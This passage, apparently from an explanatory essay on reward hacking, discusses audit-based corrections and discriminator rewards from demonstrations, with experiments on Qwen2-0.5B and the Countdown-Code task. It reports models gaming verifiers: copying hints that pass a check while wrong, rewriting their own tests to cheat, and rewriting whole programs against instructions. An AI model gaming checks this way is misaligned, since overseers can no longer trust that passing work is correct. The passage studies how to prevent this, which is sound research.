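- **Control.** Any adjustment that makes hacks rarer in the first world makes correct answers rarer in the second. So no adjustment based only on the record can promise fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers.

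The argument resembles Maskin's proof that monotonicity is necessary, with the two worlds in place of the two states. The third limit covers common precautions such as penalising a model for moving far from its starting point. Such a penalty restricts how much the model changes but doesn't favour correct answers over hacks.

These are worst-case results, so a monitor may still work well on a particular task. Someone who knows the calendar can rule out the second world, but that knowledge has to come from outside the record.

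### Audits that break the tie

An *audit* supplies such knowledge by revealing whether an accepted answer is correct. The researchers' proposed correction moves the parameters in the direction that makes audited hacks rarer. Since hacks and correct answers share parameters, this may also suppress correct answers. The researchers therefore remove the part of the correction that would affect the acceptance rate. Acceptance then grows as fast as it would without the correction, so any reduction in hacks from the correction comes with an equal gain in correct answers.

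Hacks provably become rarer and correct answers more common if the audits cover all the hacks the model produces and the correction outweighs the pull of the verifier's reward. If the correction stays strong enough throughout training, the share of hacks falls towards a limit, which is lower when the correction is stronger. The method can still work with partial audits if the audited hacks point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

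The language-model test used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a given table, producing twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so a copied hint would pass the check despite being wrong. The model first learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. It then trained for 20 rounds on 320 answers in total, and the results are averages over five runs.

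| Training | Correct | Accepted by the verifier | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30.5% | 69.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's reward only | 2.2% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% | 98.9% | 1.7% |
| With audits of a quarter of them | 95.2% | 99.5% | 4.4% |
| Audits of a quarter, without protecting acceptance | 96.1% | 99.5% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Protecting the acceptance rate raised correctness sooner but did not change its final level.

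The simpler correction works because it changes the reward. Training on acceptance minus λ times the probability of a hack is the same as giving 1 for a correct answer and 1 − λ for a hack, so the two no longer tie and only correct answers are optimal. Random audits give the same reward on average, as long as each one counts for more when audits are rarer. Like the hidden test for a random year, audits break the tie only if every hack has some chance of being exposed.

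The experiment's conditions favoured the method, because the audits were always right and the model could already solve the task about a third of the time. If the verifier also rejected some correct answers, total correctness could fall even as hacks became rarer.

### Demonstrations as a guide

Demonstrations of good work can also influence which rewarded solution a model learns, without anyone labelling its answers. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell demonstrations from the first model's answers. The reward for an answer is the verifier's verdict, 0 or 1, multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. They update the discriminator throughout training, so a trick earns less reward once the model overuses it.

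In one experiment, the model learned to repair faulty programs, with 22,000 human repairs as training examples. Training on the tests alone made it rewrite whole programs, although it was instructed not to. With the discriminator added, it made small changes like those in the human repairs, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone. Both kinds of repair pass the tests, so the human examples determined which kind the model learned to make.

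Damani and colleagues also used Countdown-Code, the puzzle task in which a model can rewrite its own test. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. Training on the verifier alone produced cheating more than 96% of the time, even with penalties for moving away from the model trained to imitate the demonstrations. With the discriminator, cheating ended at about 1%, and the share of puzzles really solved rose from 20% to 60%, close to what training on the true reward achieved. Cheating increased briefly around step 30, and they suspect it then fell because the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the model. Adding the verifier and discriminator rewards instead of multiplying them worked less well, because a cheat that the discriminator recognised still earned the verifier's point.

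The paper doesn't claim that the method always prevents reward hacking. If a model can solve every puzzle and the discriminator is perfect, the optimal policy is to match the demonstrations exactly, which here would mean cheating a tenth of the time. The observed cheating rate of 1% is better than the reward guarantees, so it depends on how training happened to go. The method also works only if the discriminator can see a difference between the unintended solution and the demonstrations. A special case hidden in a plausible small repair might pass for human work.

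### When to pay for the guarantee

Whether to insist that every equilibrium be good depends on the price, the harm and the chance of ending up in a bad one. In Winter's contract, excluding the bad equilibrium costs 2.7 more than relying on the good one. If the workers end up shirking, the project succeeds only 20% of the time instead of 90%, although the employer also pays out less in bonuses. If a success is worth V to her, the guarantee is worth buying when

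(chance of joint shirking) × (0.7V − 2.8) > 2.7.

| Value of a success | Chance of joint shirking above which the guarantee pays |
|---|---|
| 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 100 | 4% |

A designer with little at stake can reasonably accept the risk that participants end up in the bad equilibrium, particularly if they prefer the good one and it is also safer for them. The risk is much higher when participants do better in the bad equilibrium, as the sales managers do, or when one mistake is enough to start a shift towards it.

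In training, ruling out unintended optima often takes few audits, as the 72 audits suggest, but the chance of reaching one is hard to estimate. It depends on how the model starts and on how its answers share parameters, and the training record doesn't show which optimum the model reached. Even a designer who only wants to know whether training reached the intended one therefore has to audit some answers. She can then use some of those audits in the reward and keep the rest to check the result. Neither use helps with errors that the auditor can't recognise, such as the missing diamond behind a tampered camera.
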